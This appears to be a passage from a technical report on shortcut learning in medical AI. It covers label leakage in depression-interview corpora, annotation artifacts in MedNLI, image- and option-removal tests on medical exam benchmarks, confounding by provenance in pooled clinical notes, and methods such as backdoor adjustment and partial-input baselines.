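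A masking experiment would be easy to run, because a prompted model needs no retraining. Researchers could replace every mention of a diagnosis, therapy or psychiatric medication with a neutral marker in one copy of the transcripts, and delete the same amount of other text from a second copy as a control. If the AUC fell much further for the first copy, the models would be relying on disclosures. The marker would have to appear equally often in every transcript so that models couldn't use it to infer the label.

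Some developers keep disclosures on purpose. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) added written symptom summaries to DAIC-WOZ so that models could learn to explain their decisions. If a participant answers yes when Ellie asks about a diagnosis of depression, the summary must begin with their reported history of depression. This is reasonable for a clinician's notes, which should include a patient's history.

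The summaries are also contaminated, because the annotators used each participant's PHQ-8 answers to decide which symptoms to look for in the transcript. A summary may therefore include a symptom that a reader without the questionnaire would have missed. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to find supporting passages where possible and to adjust a symptom if the conversation clearly contradicted the questionnaire. Even so, a model that closely matches these summaries is partly matching the questionnaire answers, and the label is based on those same answers.

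Disclosures of a diagnosis are of little use to a tool meant to find depression that nobody has noticed, because the people it needs to find have no diagnosis to disclose. A high score on a corpus full of disclosures is weak evidence of how well the tool would work for those people.

Models can also mistake past symptoms for current ones. Among the students, the models' wrong "yes" answers based on the life-history interview often came from talk of past problems or of getting better, although the prompt asked only about the past two weeks. Changing the models' low-confidence "yes" answers to "no" raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the interview score from 0.57 to 0.64. This removes weakly supported "yes" answers of every kind, so it doesn't specifically correct mistakes about time.

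### Could the models have seen the corpus before?

A prompted model could still have learned the labels if the corpus was in its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned language. Ishikawa and Duke consider this unlikely for DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC because researchers must apply for access and the transcripts are not openly available on the web. But they say they can't rule it out because they can't inspect their model's training data.

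Controlled access does not fully contain the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Burdisso and colleagues report that papers had cited the corpus more than 1,000 times by 2024, and some of those papers print interview excerpts along with the label. Teams may also send transcripts to commercial services, whose terms determine what happens to the text. *Dep-LLM*'s comparison with commercial models presumably required this. Lin, however, ran every model on a local workstation because of the corpus's license.

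*EarlyDx* (2026) gives an example of a test for memorization, using MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records that, like DAIC-WOZ, is under controlled access. The team cut radiology reports off halfway through the findings, asked each model to continue them, and compared the result with the real ending. They also compared it with a randomly chosen report as a control, because radiologists use many stock phrases that could produce overlap without memorization. An open-weight model's text overlapped almost no more with the real ending than with the random report. For the proprietary models, the evidence was too weak to establish memorization or to rule out earlier exposure. *EarlyDx* notes that no test of this kind can detect exposure that changed a model's behavior without leaving it able to recite the text.

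The same test would work on DAIC-WOZ if it used only participants' answers, because a model could guess Ellie's lines, which come from a fixed set. Researchers could also give a model only a participant number and ask for that participant's PHQ-8 score. None of the DAIC-WOZ studies described here appears to have run either test.

The published scores make it unlikely that the models memorized all the labels, since the commercial models misclassified 10 to 14 of 47 people. Partial exposure to the labels could still have helped them classify a few participants correctly, and on a test set this small, three or four people are enough to change which model ranks first.

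## MedNLI: medical inference answered without the patient's record

In the cases so far, the label described a patient and came from a questionnaire, a diagnosis or a laboratory test. In MedNLI, a dataset for testing whether models can draw conclusions from medical notes, doctors started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Their writing habits created an artifact that often lets a simple program guess the label from the sentence without the patient's record.

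MedNLI is a dataset for natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The premise is a sentence from a patient's medical history. The answer is meant to depend on how the two sentences relate, so a model should not be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

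### Three sentences for every note

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, took 4,683 sentences from the "Past Medical History" sections of the MIMIC hospital records. Access to patient data is restricted, so they had four clinicians write the hypotheses instead of an online crowd. The clinicians wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every note sentence, which made 14,049 pairs. This took six weeks, and each clinician wrote about 3,500 hypotheses if they split the work equally.

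An invented example shows what this instruction encourages:

| Note sentence | Definitely true | Might be true | Definitely false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with pneumonia, started on ceftriaxone. | The patient received antibiotics. | The patient is a smoker. | The patient's lungs are normal. |
| Hip fracture after a fall last winter. | The patient has had an injury. | The patient has osteoporosis. | The patient has no history of falls. |

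Someone who had read a few hundred such rows could guess the labels quite well with the first column covered. The quickest way to contradict a note about an illness is to say that the patient is well. Using a vague word such as "injury" is a safe way to write a sentence that must be true, and adding a common condition or habit that the note doesn't mention is an easy way to write one that might be true. Every sentence in the table follows the instruction correctly, and the artifact appears only when the same choices recur over thousands of sentences.

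The clinicians' instructions included an example of each habit. For a patient with type II diabetes, the true sentence mentioned a chronic condition, the possible one mentioned hypertension, and the false one mentioned normal insulin levels without medication. The clinicians may have followed these examples, but tired or hurried writers might have written this way anyway.

### Classifying without the note

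Researchers had just found the same problem in general-purpose datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI, in which crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each photo caption, and MultiNLI, which applied the method to other kinds of text. They trained fastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI's, compared with 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label. They suspected that the instructions had influenced the workers' wording. For a caption about two dogs in a field, the SNLI instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were typical of the entailed sentences in the dataset.

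Romanov and Shivade had followed the SNLI procedure, so they ran the same check. The classifier scored 61.9% on MedNLI without the notes, and they reported this in their paper's limitations section. They did not investigate which words the classifier used.

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, tested whether MedNLI can be answered without the patient's note. Their fastText classifier labeled 62.6% of the 1,422 test pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, since the three labels are equally common. It did best on contradictions (345 of 474 correct) and worst on entailments (255 of 474). This is a partial-input test, like the interviewer-only model on DAIC-WOZ. As Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a high score means that a model could ignore the note, not that models with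 access to the note do so.

When Herlihy and Rudinger gave the same type of classifier the note as well, its score fell to about 51%, because fastText averages the weights of all the words in the two sentences rather than comparing the sentences. The words of a note add the same amount whichever of its three hypotheses follows, so they can't help tell the three apart. They also dilute the useful words, because an average note sentence has 20 words and an average hypothesis has about 6.

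The fall to 51% therefore doesn't mean the notes are useless. InferSent, a neural network that compares the two sentences, reached 73.5% in Romanov and Shivade's experiments. But a crude classifier scores only 11 points lower without the note, so InferSent's score on its own greatly overstates how much medical inference the network had learned.

MedNLI remains in use. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tests 56 language models on it, and GPT-5-mini reaches 88.6% in English. *HealMed* (2026) includes part of it in a nine-language benchmark for current models. A prompted model that hasn't been trained on MedNLI's labels might still guess that "the patient's lungs are normal" is false, simply because hospital notes are about sick people.

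### Which words and habits reveal the label

To find the telltale words, Herlihy and Rudinger used **pointwise mutual information** (PMI), which compares how often a word w occurs with a label c to how often it would if the two were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

A value of 0 means no association, and each additional point means that the word and label occur together twice as often as expected.

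Suppose that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and that the word "normal" occurs 300 times, 240 of them in contradictions. We would expect 100 by chance, so the PMI is log₂ 2.4 = 1.26. A rare drug name that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of log₂ 3 = 1.58. It ranks higher, although five occurrences could easily be a coincidence. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore added 50 to each word's count under each of the three labels before calculating. "Normal" then has 290 of 450 occurrences in contradictions and a PMI of 0.95, while the drug name has 55 of 155 and a PMI of 0.09.

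The terms most typical of entailment in MedNLI include "possible", "high risk" and "comorbidities". "Smoking", "obesity" and "joint pain" are typical of neutral sentences, and "normal heart rhythm" and "no history of cancer" are typical of contradictions. Each of the top 15 terms for a label occurs in less than half a percent of that label's sentences, partly because the team joined medical phrases into single terms before counting. For example, "normal vision" and "normal heart rhythm" were counted separately. The classifier used the original words, so it could learn from "normal" directly. Sentence length, a useful cue in SNLI, differs little between MedNLI's labels.

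Herlihy and Rudinger then brought the notes back in to test for three habits, using a standard hierarchy of medical terms to find pairs that fit each one:

| Habit | What the hypothesis does | Most common label | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | Replaces a specific term in the note with a more general one | Entailment | 45.2% |
| Probable cause | Offers a likely cause, such as smoking or alcoholism | Neutral | 57.8% |
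| "Everything is fine" | Repeats a term from the note with a negation or a word such as "normal" | Contradiction | 83.8% |

If the habits were unrelated to the labels, each share would be about 33%. All three differ from that by far more than would be expected by chance.

The three patterns are also much rarer than a reader might infer from the 83.8%. Herlihy and Rudinger don't report how many pairs fit each pattern, but their test statistics limit how many there can be. About 750 of the 14,049 pairs fit "everything is fine", and the three patterns together cover at most 15%. A program that gave the most common label whenever a pattern applied, and guessed otherwise, would score no more than 38%. The three habits as measured therefore explain only a small part of the classifier's 62.6%. The rest must come from looser versions that the matching rules missed, such as a sentence about normal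 health that repeats no term from the note, or from habits that haven't been identified.

### Adversarial filtering

One possible repair is to remove the pairs that are too easy. Herlihy and Rudinger used AFLite, an **adversarial filtering** algorithm, which means that it uses classifiers to find and remove examples they can solve. It works in rounds:

1. Turn each pair into a list of numbers by averaging numerical representations of its words. In the main version, only the hypothesis goes in.
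2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 5,620 pairs, and test each on the pairs it did not train on.
3. Give every pair a score, the share of these tests in which a classifier labeled it correctly.
4. Move up to 500 of the highest-scoring pairs to an "easy" set, provided their scores are above 0.75.
5. Repeat with the remaining pairs until a round finds fewer than 500 to move or fewer than 5,620 pairs are left. Whatever remains is the "difficult" set.

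The hypothesis-only fastText classifier, trained on the original data, scored 0.63 on the full test set, 0.65 on its easy part and 0.40 on its difficult part. On the difficult part, it did almost no better than always giving the most common label, which would score 0.37.

The published scores don't quite fit the procedure. For 0.65 and 0.40 to average 0.63, the difficult part can contain only about a tenth of the test pairs, or 110 to 165. But the stopping rule should have left more than a third of the dataset in that part. With only 110 to 165 pairs, the 0.40 also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

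A more basic problem is that the algorithm's selection method causes part of the drop. It keeps the pairs that simple word-based classifiers get wrong, so another simple word-based classifier does badly on them too. This would happen whatever made the other pairs easy. A pair can be easy because of an artifact or because it involves a common, valid inference. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of "animal", which follows from "dog". A model trained without such pairs may never learn the relation.

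They also warn that filtering can create new artifacts. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two classes. They would prefer to balance such words across the labels, or to flag overused patterns while annotators are still writing. Herlihy and Rudinger likewise recommend changing the writing task, for example by having annotators choose from a fixed list of useful conclusions instead of inventing sentences.

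Using a language model to write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on a similar dataset written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

### Current models without the image

Researchers now run similar tests on medical exam questions, often by removing the picture that a question asks about. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures from multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

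This is not necessarily a fault in the model. The questions describe the patient, and a good doctor can often guess the diagnosis from the description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, when chance was 20%. (GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.)

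When the team replaced all the wrong answer options with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, as one would expect from an easier question, but its accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The model had apparently been using the original set of options as a clue. It may have recognized published questions from them or picked the option that had most in common with the others, but the experiment can't show which.

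Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. That figure includes correct answers that could come from guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept two thirds of its accuracy. If we first subtract from both scores the 20% expected from guessing, it kept about half. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 78% with them, so by the same calculation it kept less than a third.

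Another of their experiments is closer to the MedNLI test because it involves training on incomplete input. They trained a small text-only language model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the questions' wording and structure. This doesn't show that the multimodal models use the same cues, since they had not trained on ReXVQA without images.

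In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models use the image. On 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, a medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. But always answering "no" would have scored 52%, so the result is stronger evidence that those two models are weak than that there are hidden cues. The team also swapped each X-ray for another patient's. Three of the multimodal models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the right answer for the new image was the opposite, and 22% to 26% when it was the same. This suggests that those three models use the image, though not very reliably.

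### Current models without the question, or with different options

If question writers have habits in how they word correct answers, a model may be able to choose the right option without seeing the question. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 35.6% of the time when given only the four options. Its accuracy rose to 46.8% on medical ethics, because options that mention informed consent or patient autonomy tend to be right. A model can use these phrases as cues to the answer, just as it can use "normal" in MedNLI.

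In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such a cue when they have the whole question. In many exams, the right option is longer and more specific than the wrong ones. The team found 306 questions of this kind and had GPT-5.4 edit the options so that the right one no longer stood out, without changing the question, image or correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 model configurations, and models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often. The edits may have made some wrong options more plausible as well as longer. Experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edited questions medically valid, though the sample also included two other kinds of edit.

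Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a more drastic change by replacing the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. But the new task would be harder anyway, because a model must reject every specific option instead of finding the best one. Both models are also old now.

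In a much larger study, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with answer options and then without any. Another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the 31-point drop. A model that can answer 76% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options would score 82%, so removing the guesses should lower its score by about 6 points. The format probably explains some of the rest. Without the list of options, a question such as "which of the following is the best next step?" may have several reasonable answers, only one of which matches the official answer. Recognizing an answer is also easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. The drop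 shows that exam scores overstate what models can produce unaided, but it doesn't show that models reach their answers through artifacts.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The two best models did this for about a quarter of the questions. The models may have remembered these questions from training or worked them out from distinctive options. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so memorized questions are unlikely to account for most of the scores.

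### Filtering the newer benchmarks

The usual remedy is again to remove the easy questions, and it has the same weakness as in MedNLI. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. Both have five options per question, so three programs guessing independently at random would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). A large share of the discarded questions may therefore be good ones that a model answered correctly by luck. Asadi and colleagues say that the remaining questions are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

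Wang and colleagues used filtering and repairs to build a set of 1,000 questions. Without images, models score 5.2% on it, while guessing would score roughly 20%. Removing cues would only lower scores to chance, so this result suggests that the selection favored questions whose text leads these models to a wrong answer. With the complete question and image, the models reach only 26.6%. Faulty questions may explain some of the errors that experts and models make on such a set. In a sample of 70 wrong answers, the team attributed 29 mainly to faulty questions or data.

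## Clinical notes pooled from two hospitals

Few hospitals have enough labelled records to train a model on their own, so researchers often merge collections from several. Merging can create an artifact that neither collection has alone. Suppose one hospital's notes record a condition more often than another's, and the two hospitals write their notes differently. In the merged data, anything that marks a note as the first hospital's, such as a local abbreviation, also predicts the condition. The institution or collection a record comes from is its **provenance**, and researchers call this problem **confounding by provenance**.

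*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) describes a deliberate worst case in which all the training images with malignant tumors came from one collection and all the negative images came from another. Two neural networks trained on these images classified only 50% and 53% of images from a third collection correctly, because they labeled almost every image malignant. When each class contained training images from more than one collection, the same two designs reached 85% and 89%.

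### Two sources with different rates

Most merged datasets are less lopsided. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied one of these, the Social History Annotation Corpus, in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. It contains the parts of clinical notes that describe a patient's drug use, employment and living situation. Some of the notes are about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW), and the others are about intensive-care patients in MIMIC, the hospital database behind MedNLI. The model must decide whether a note documents current or past drug abuse.

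| Source | Notes | Notes recording drug abuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |

A program that knew only each note's source, and ranked every UW note above every MIMIC note, would have an AUC of 0.62.

The gap is probably a poor measure of how common drug abuse is at either hospital. The corpus's creators chose 71% of their training notes by active learning, in which a program picks the notes to annotate next. They did this to find more notes that mention risk factors such as drug use and homelessness. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling differences between the two sites. Chronic pain patients and intensive-care patients may also differ in their drug use, but even if they do, 41% isn't a fixed rate for notes from UW.

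As with other shortcuts, testing on held-out notes from the same pool can't reveal the problem. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* compared ordinary evaluation with tests on outside data, using 13 clinical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and discharge summaries. Ordinary evaluation overestimated accuracy by 20% on average, which the paper attributes to shortcuts from how the data were acquired.

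### What happens when the rates reverse

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, divide the shortcut into two steps. If W stands for the features of a note that reveal only its source z, then

P(drug abuse | W) = Σ_z P(drug abuse | z) × P(z | W).

The last two factors are the source's rate of drug abuse and the model's ability to recognize the source. The model will probably still recognize the source after deployment, because hospitals keep writing in their own styles, but the rate can change quickly. Tan and colleagues give the example of a hospital that first supplies notes selected because they are likely to mention substance abuse, and later sends notes from its ordinary clinical work. The model would then overestimate substance abuse at that hospital.

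In an invented example, hospitals A and B supply 1,000 notes each. Drug abuse appears in 70% of A's notes and 20% of B's. At each hospital, 600 notes are explicit about drug abuse, and the model classifies them all correctly. The other 400 are vague, but drug abuse is as common in them as in the hospital's explicit notes. For these, the model predicts drug abuse if the note is in A's style and no drug abuse if it is in B's. Those predictions are right for 280 of A's vague notes and 320 of B's. If the hospitals' rates then swap, the same predictions are right for only 80 of A's vague notes and 120 of B's.

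| Model | Correct at original rates | Correct at reversed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the hospital's style for vague notes | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |
| Answers "no" to every vague note | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) | 1,640 of 2,000 (82%) |

The first model is now right on 25% of the vague notes, which is worse than tossing a coin. The overall share of notes with drug abuse stays at 45% after the swap, so a team that monitored only that figure would not notice the problem.

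### Backdoor adjustment

Ding and colleagues tried to repair this with **backdoor adjustment**, a method from causal inference. Epidemiologists might use it to estimate how kidney disease affects mortality while controlling for age, which influences both. Landeiro and Culotta had adapted it to text classification. The formula is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where y is the label, x is the text and z is the source. P(y | x, z) is the probability of drug abuse given this text and this source. P(z) is the share of the training notes that come from that source.

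The team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In training, each note has its text features plus two that identify its source, set to (10, 0) for a UW note and (0, 10) for a MIMIC note. The training procedure penalizes large weights, and using 10 instead of 1 lets the classifier account for the difference between the hospitals with a tenth of the weight. Using the source features therefore incurs a smaller penalty than spreading the difference over many words.

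Once the source features account for the difference in rates, a word that only marks a note as UW's adds no predictive information, so its weight should stay close to zero. A word such as "heroin" keeps its weight because it still separates notes *within* each hospital.

When classifying a new note, the model doesn't use the note's source, even when it is known. It calculates one probability as if the note came from UW and another as if it came from MIMIC, then averages the two, weighted by P(z). Suppose the rates in training were 50% at UW and 20% at MIMIC, and the words of a note imply a probability of 0.60 at UW. The same words imply 0.27 at MIMIC. If each source supplied half of the training notes, the adjusted probability is about 0.44, whichever source the note came from.

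The method requires a source label for every training note. It also assumes that the deployed model will receive notes from the same sources, so it offers no particular protection at a third hospital with its own style.

### A stress test that changes the rates

To test the repair, Ding and colleagues drew training sets of 2,000 notes in which 50% of UW notes and 20% of MIMIC notes recorded drug abuse. They then drew test sets of 500 notes with different rates, which they described by the ratio

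α = P(drug abuse | MIMIC) / P(drug abuse | UW).

In the training data, α is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The team kept the overall rate of drug abuse and the mix of sources the same in training and testing, so only the link between source and label changed. If half the notes come from each source, the overall rate is 35%, and the ratios correspond to these rates:

| α in the test set | UW notes with drug abuse | MIMIC notes with drug abuse |
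|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 0.4 (as in training) | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2.5 (reversed) | 20% | 50% |

Varying both α and the mix of sources gave 1,287 settings, and the team repeated each one five times with newly drawn notes.

They measured performance by the **area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every classifier cut-off, and lowering the cut-off usually raises recall but lowers precision. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area about equal to the share of positive notes, which is 0.35 here.

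With features that recorded only which words a note contained, the adjusted models scored between 0.90 and 0.94 at all ratios, and the unadjusted models scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The unadjusted models scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than the adjusted ones as drug abuse became more common in the MIMIC notes, but 0.01 to 0.02 higher when it became more common in the UW notes.

We should expect this small drop in performance if the adjustment works. At ratios below 0.4, the hospital predicts the label even better than it did in training, so a model that uses it scores higher on the test. A team that knew its rates would shift in that direction would do slightly better without the adjustment, but few teams know this in advance.

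The gain in AUPRC must come entirely from the different word weights learned in training, not from the averaging step. AUPRC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks the notes. In this logistic regression, a note with a higher text score has a higher probability under both sources, so averaging changes the probabilities but never the order. Averaging matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves or applies a fixed cut-off to them.

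Ding and colleagues repeated the test with Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns each note into 384 numbers representing its meaning. Scores ranged more widely, from 0.82 to 0.94. At the highest ratios, adjustment improved scores by 0.04 to 0.06, but even the adjusted models' scores fell more than those of the models based on single words. One likely reason is that the classifier can ignore a single word specific to one hospital, whereas each of the 384 numbers may mix the hospital's style with the note's content.

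The shortcut does fairly little damage in this corpus, even in extreme tests. Many social histories presumably state outright whether the patient uses drugs, so few notes are as vague as those in the invented example.

### Balancing the sources instead

Provenance is a confounder because it is linked to both the text and the label. *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) describes ways to address each link. One can give every source the same proportion of each label, or change the model so that it no longer infers the source from the text.

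The first approach resembles the matching used on the COVID-19 test set but applies to the training data. In the full drug abuse corpus, a team could lower UW's rate to 19.8% by discarding 673 of its 1,040 positive notes. The team could instead repeat notes from the rarer combinations of source and label.

Tan and colleagues compared such balancing with 15 more elaborate methods, including the adversarial learning that other teams used to hide gender and speaker identity. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on data in which positive notes were four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested it with the rates reversed. They used the drug abuse notes and added a second task, predicting whether patients would die in the hospital from MIMIC notes covering the first 48 hours of their stay. For that task, the "source" was the route of admission, with emergency room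 admissions in one group and referrals and normal deliveries in the other. Each score is the model's accuracy on the group of notes where it did worst.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Balanced by repeating notes | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Balanced by discarding notes | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Best of the 15 other methods on each task | 0.87 | 0.45 |

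Balancing did at least as well as every other method on both tasks. The gain on drug abuse was barely larger than the variation between training runs, but the gain on deaths was clearer. Notes from the first two days can't record whether the patient later died, so the model has less explicit evidence to use instead of the shortcut. Even with balanced training, the model got only 47% right in the worst group, so much of the difficulty must come from something else.

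Backdoor adjustment did badly with fine-tuned BERT, scoring 0.52 on the drug abuse notes. Tan and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because its designers did not intend it for networks trained this way. They ran it only with default settings, which may also have lowered its score. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how the network represents the text, so the representation can still encode the hospital despite the separate source feature.

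Accuracy at the original rates was a poor guide to accuracy after the shift, and stopping training at a different point didn't help. But worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of α, which explained 86% to 97% of its variation on the three datasets with distinct sources. A team could therefore use the stress test to fit this line before deployment, then estimate the model's accuracy from it as the rates change. The team would still have to label a sample of new notes from each hospital, because α can't be calculated without labels.

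### Larger language models and dementia speech

Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, took the second approach, changing the model, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of numbers to place before every note. They first trained this sequence to make the model detect drug abuse. They then worked out how the sequence would have to change for the model to identify the hospital, and subtracted a scaled version of that change.

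They tested the result with the hospitals' rates reversed. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, their method reached an AUPRC of 0.92 on the drug abuse notes, against 0.86 for a simpler form of subtraction. When the training data had the opposite imbalance, the scores were only 0.65 and 0.58, and they varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Testing a repair in only one direction can therefore be misleading about how well it works.

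The benefit also depended on the model. These are average AUPRCs across a range of shifts, on the drug abuse notes and a hate speech dataset:

| Model | Simpler subtraction | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The largest model did best and gained nothing from the new method over the simpler one. Both methods subtract information about the source, so larger models may still need a repair. A fair test would include the same model with no subtraction. The largest model had eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the same group of researchers produced all the studies of the drug abuse notes described here.

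Ding and colleagues report that members of their group had already encountered confounding by provenance when they added outside data to ADReSS, the matched dementia corpus. In more recent work on dementia transcripts, *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied the stress test to gender instead. They varied how common dementia was among women and men, and reversed the ratio between training and testing. They used the Pitt corpus and the Carolinas Conversation Collection, a set of interviews with older people, but did not pool them.

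For their repair, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT to detect dementia and another to detect gender. They then found the weights that changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia detector. In one Pitt experiment, the difference between women's and men's false alarm rates fell from 0.23 to 0.03, while AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Each experiment needed 750 transcripts, but the team had only 290 from Pitt, so they used many more than once. They acknowledge that this repetition may weaken their findings and that larger datasets are needed to confirm them.

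## Tests of whether a model uses the intended evidence

When researchers reversed the rates of drug abuse at two hospitals, they already knew which cue to vary. A team with a new model usually doesn't, and its tests can support three different claims about a suspected cue:

- The cue is **available**. It predicts the label in the dataset, so a model could exploit it.
- A particular model **uses** the cue. Its output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same.
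- The model **needs** the cue. Without it, the model does no better than guessing.

As before, an input consists of intended evidence E and a remainder R. The cue in R is available if some model g(R) predicts the label better than guessing for people outside the training data. A model f uses the cue if f(E, R) differs from f(E, R′) for some substitute R′. The cue is necessary for f's performance if f's score falls to the level of guessing once R carries no information about the label.

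An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tests separately whether a cue is available, used and needed. They added a faint watermark to 80% of their dog photos and 20% of their cat photos, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. Guessing from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time, so the cue was available. The networks had an average AUC of 0.92 on test photos with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they used it. Because 0.79 is still far above chance, they didn't need the watermark to distinguish cats from dogs.

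The same networks scored 0.86 on photos with no watermark. Removing a cue can lower the score less than making it uninformative, probably because every photo loses the same evidence and their ranking stays largely the same. Teams should therefore report which of the two they did.

An interviewer-only score on DAIC-WOZ establishes only that a cue is available.

### Baselines that ignore the intended evidence

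The easiest test is to score one baseline that always gives the same answer and another that guesses at random, then train a small model on background variables alone. For an interview corpus, these variables might include gender, session number, recruitment route and recording length. The background model must be trained and tested on the same people as the main model and scored with the same metric.

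If a model given only background variables does as well as the main model, the main model's score is no evidence that it has learned anything more. This doesn't prove that the main model uses those variables, as the recruitment route in the COVID-19 data illustrates. If the background model does no better than chance, that is reassuring only about the variables it was given.

The usual mistake is to choose a metric that hides a weak result. Sha and colleagues tried to detect depression from voice recordings of participants, about 13% of whom were depressed. Their random forest, a standard classifier, was 78% accurate, but always answering "not depressed" would have been 87% accurate. The classifier's Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals 0 for any constant answer, was 0.01.

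Two reasonable metrics can also give conflicting results. Danylenko and Unold's audio model, trained without speaker leakage, had a slightly smaller average error than a baseline that always guessed the training average. But its R², the share of variance explained, was about −0.06. A negative value means the model's squared errors were larger than those from always guessing the test group's average score.

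### Partial-input tests

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut training data.
4. Test it on the cut test data.

Retraining the model after deleting the answers matters because running the existing model on what is left mostly shows how it reacts to an unfamiliar kind of input.

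A high score from a model given only part of the input shows that this part predicts the label, but not that models given the complete input rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues sorted their test examples by whether the partial-input model had classified them correctly. On SNLI, the general-purpose dataset whose method MedNLI copied, the best model given the complete input scored 93% on the examples the partial-input model got right and 73% on the rest. This gap is consistent with the model using the same cue as the partial-input model, but the second group may also contain harder examples. The 73% is well above the roughly one-third expected from guessing, so the model could do much of the task without the cue.

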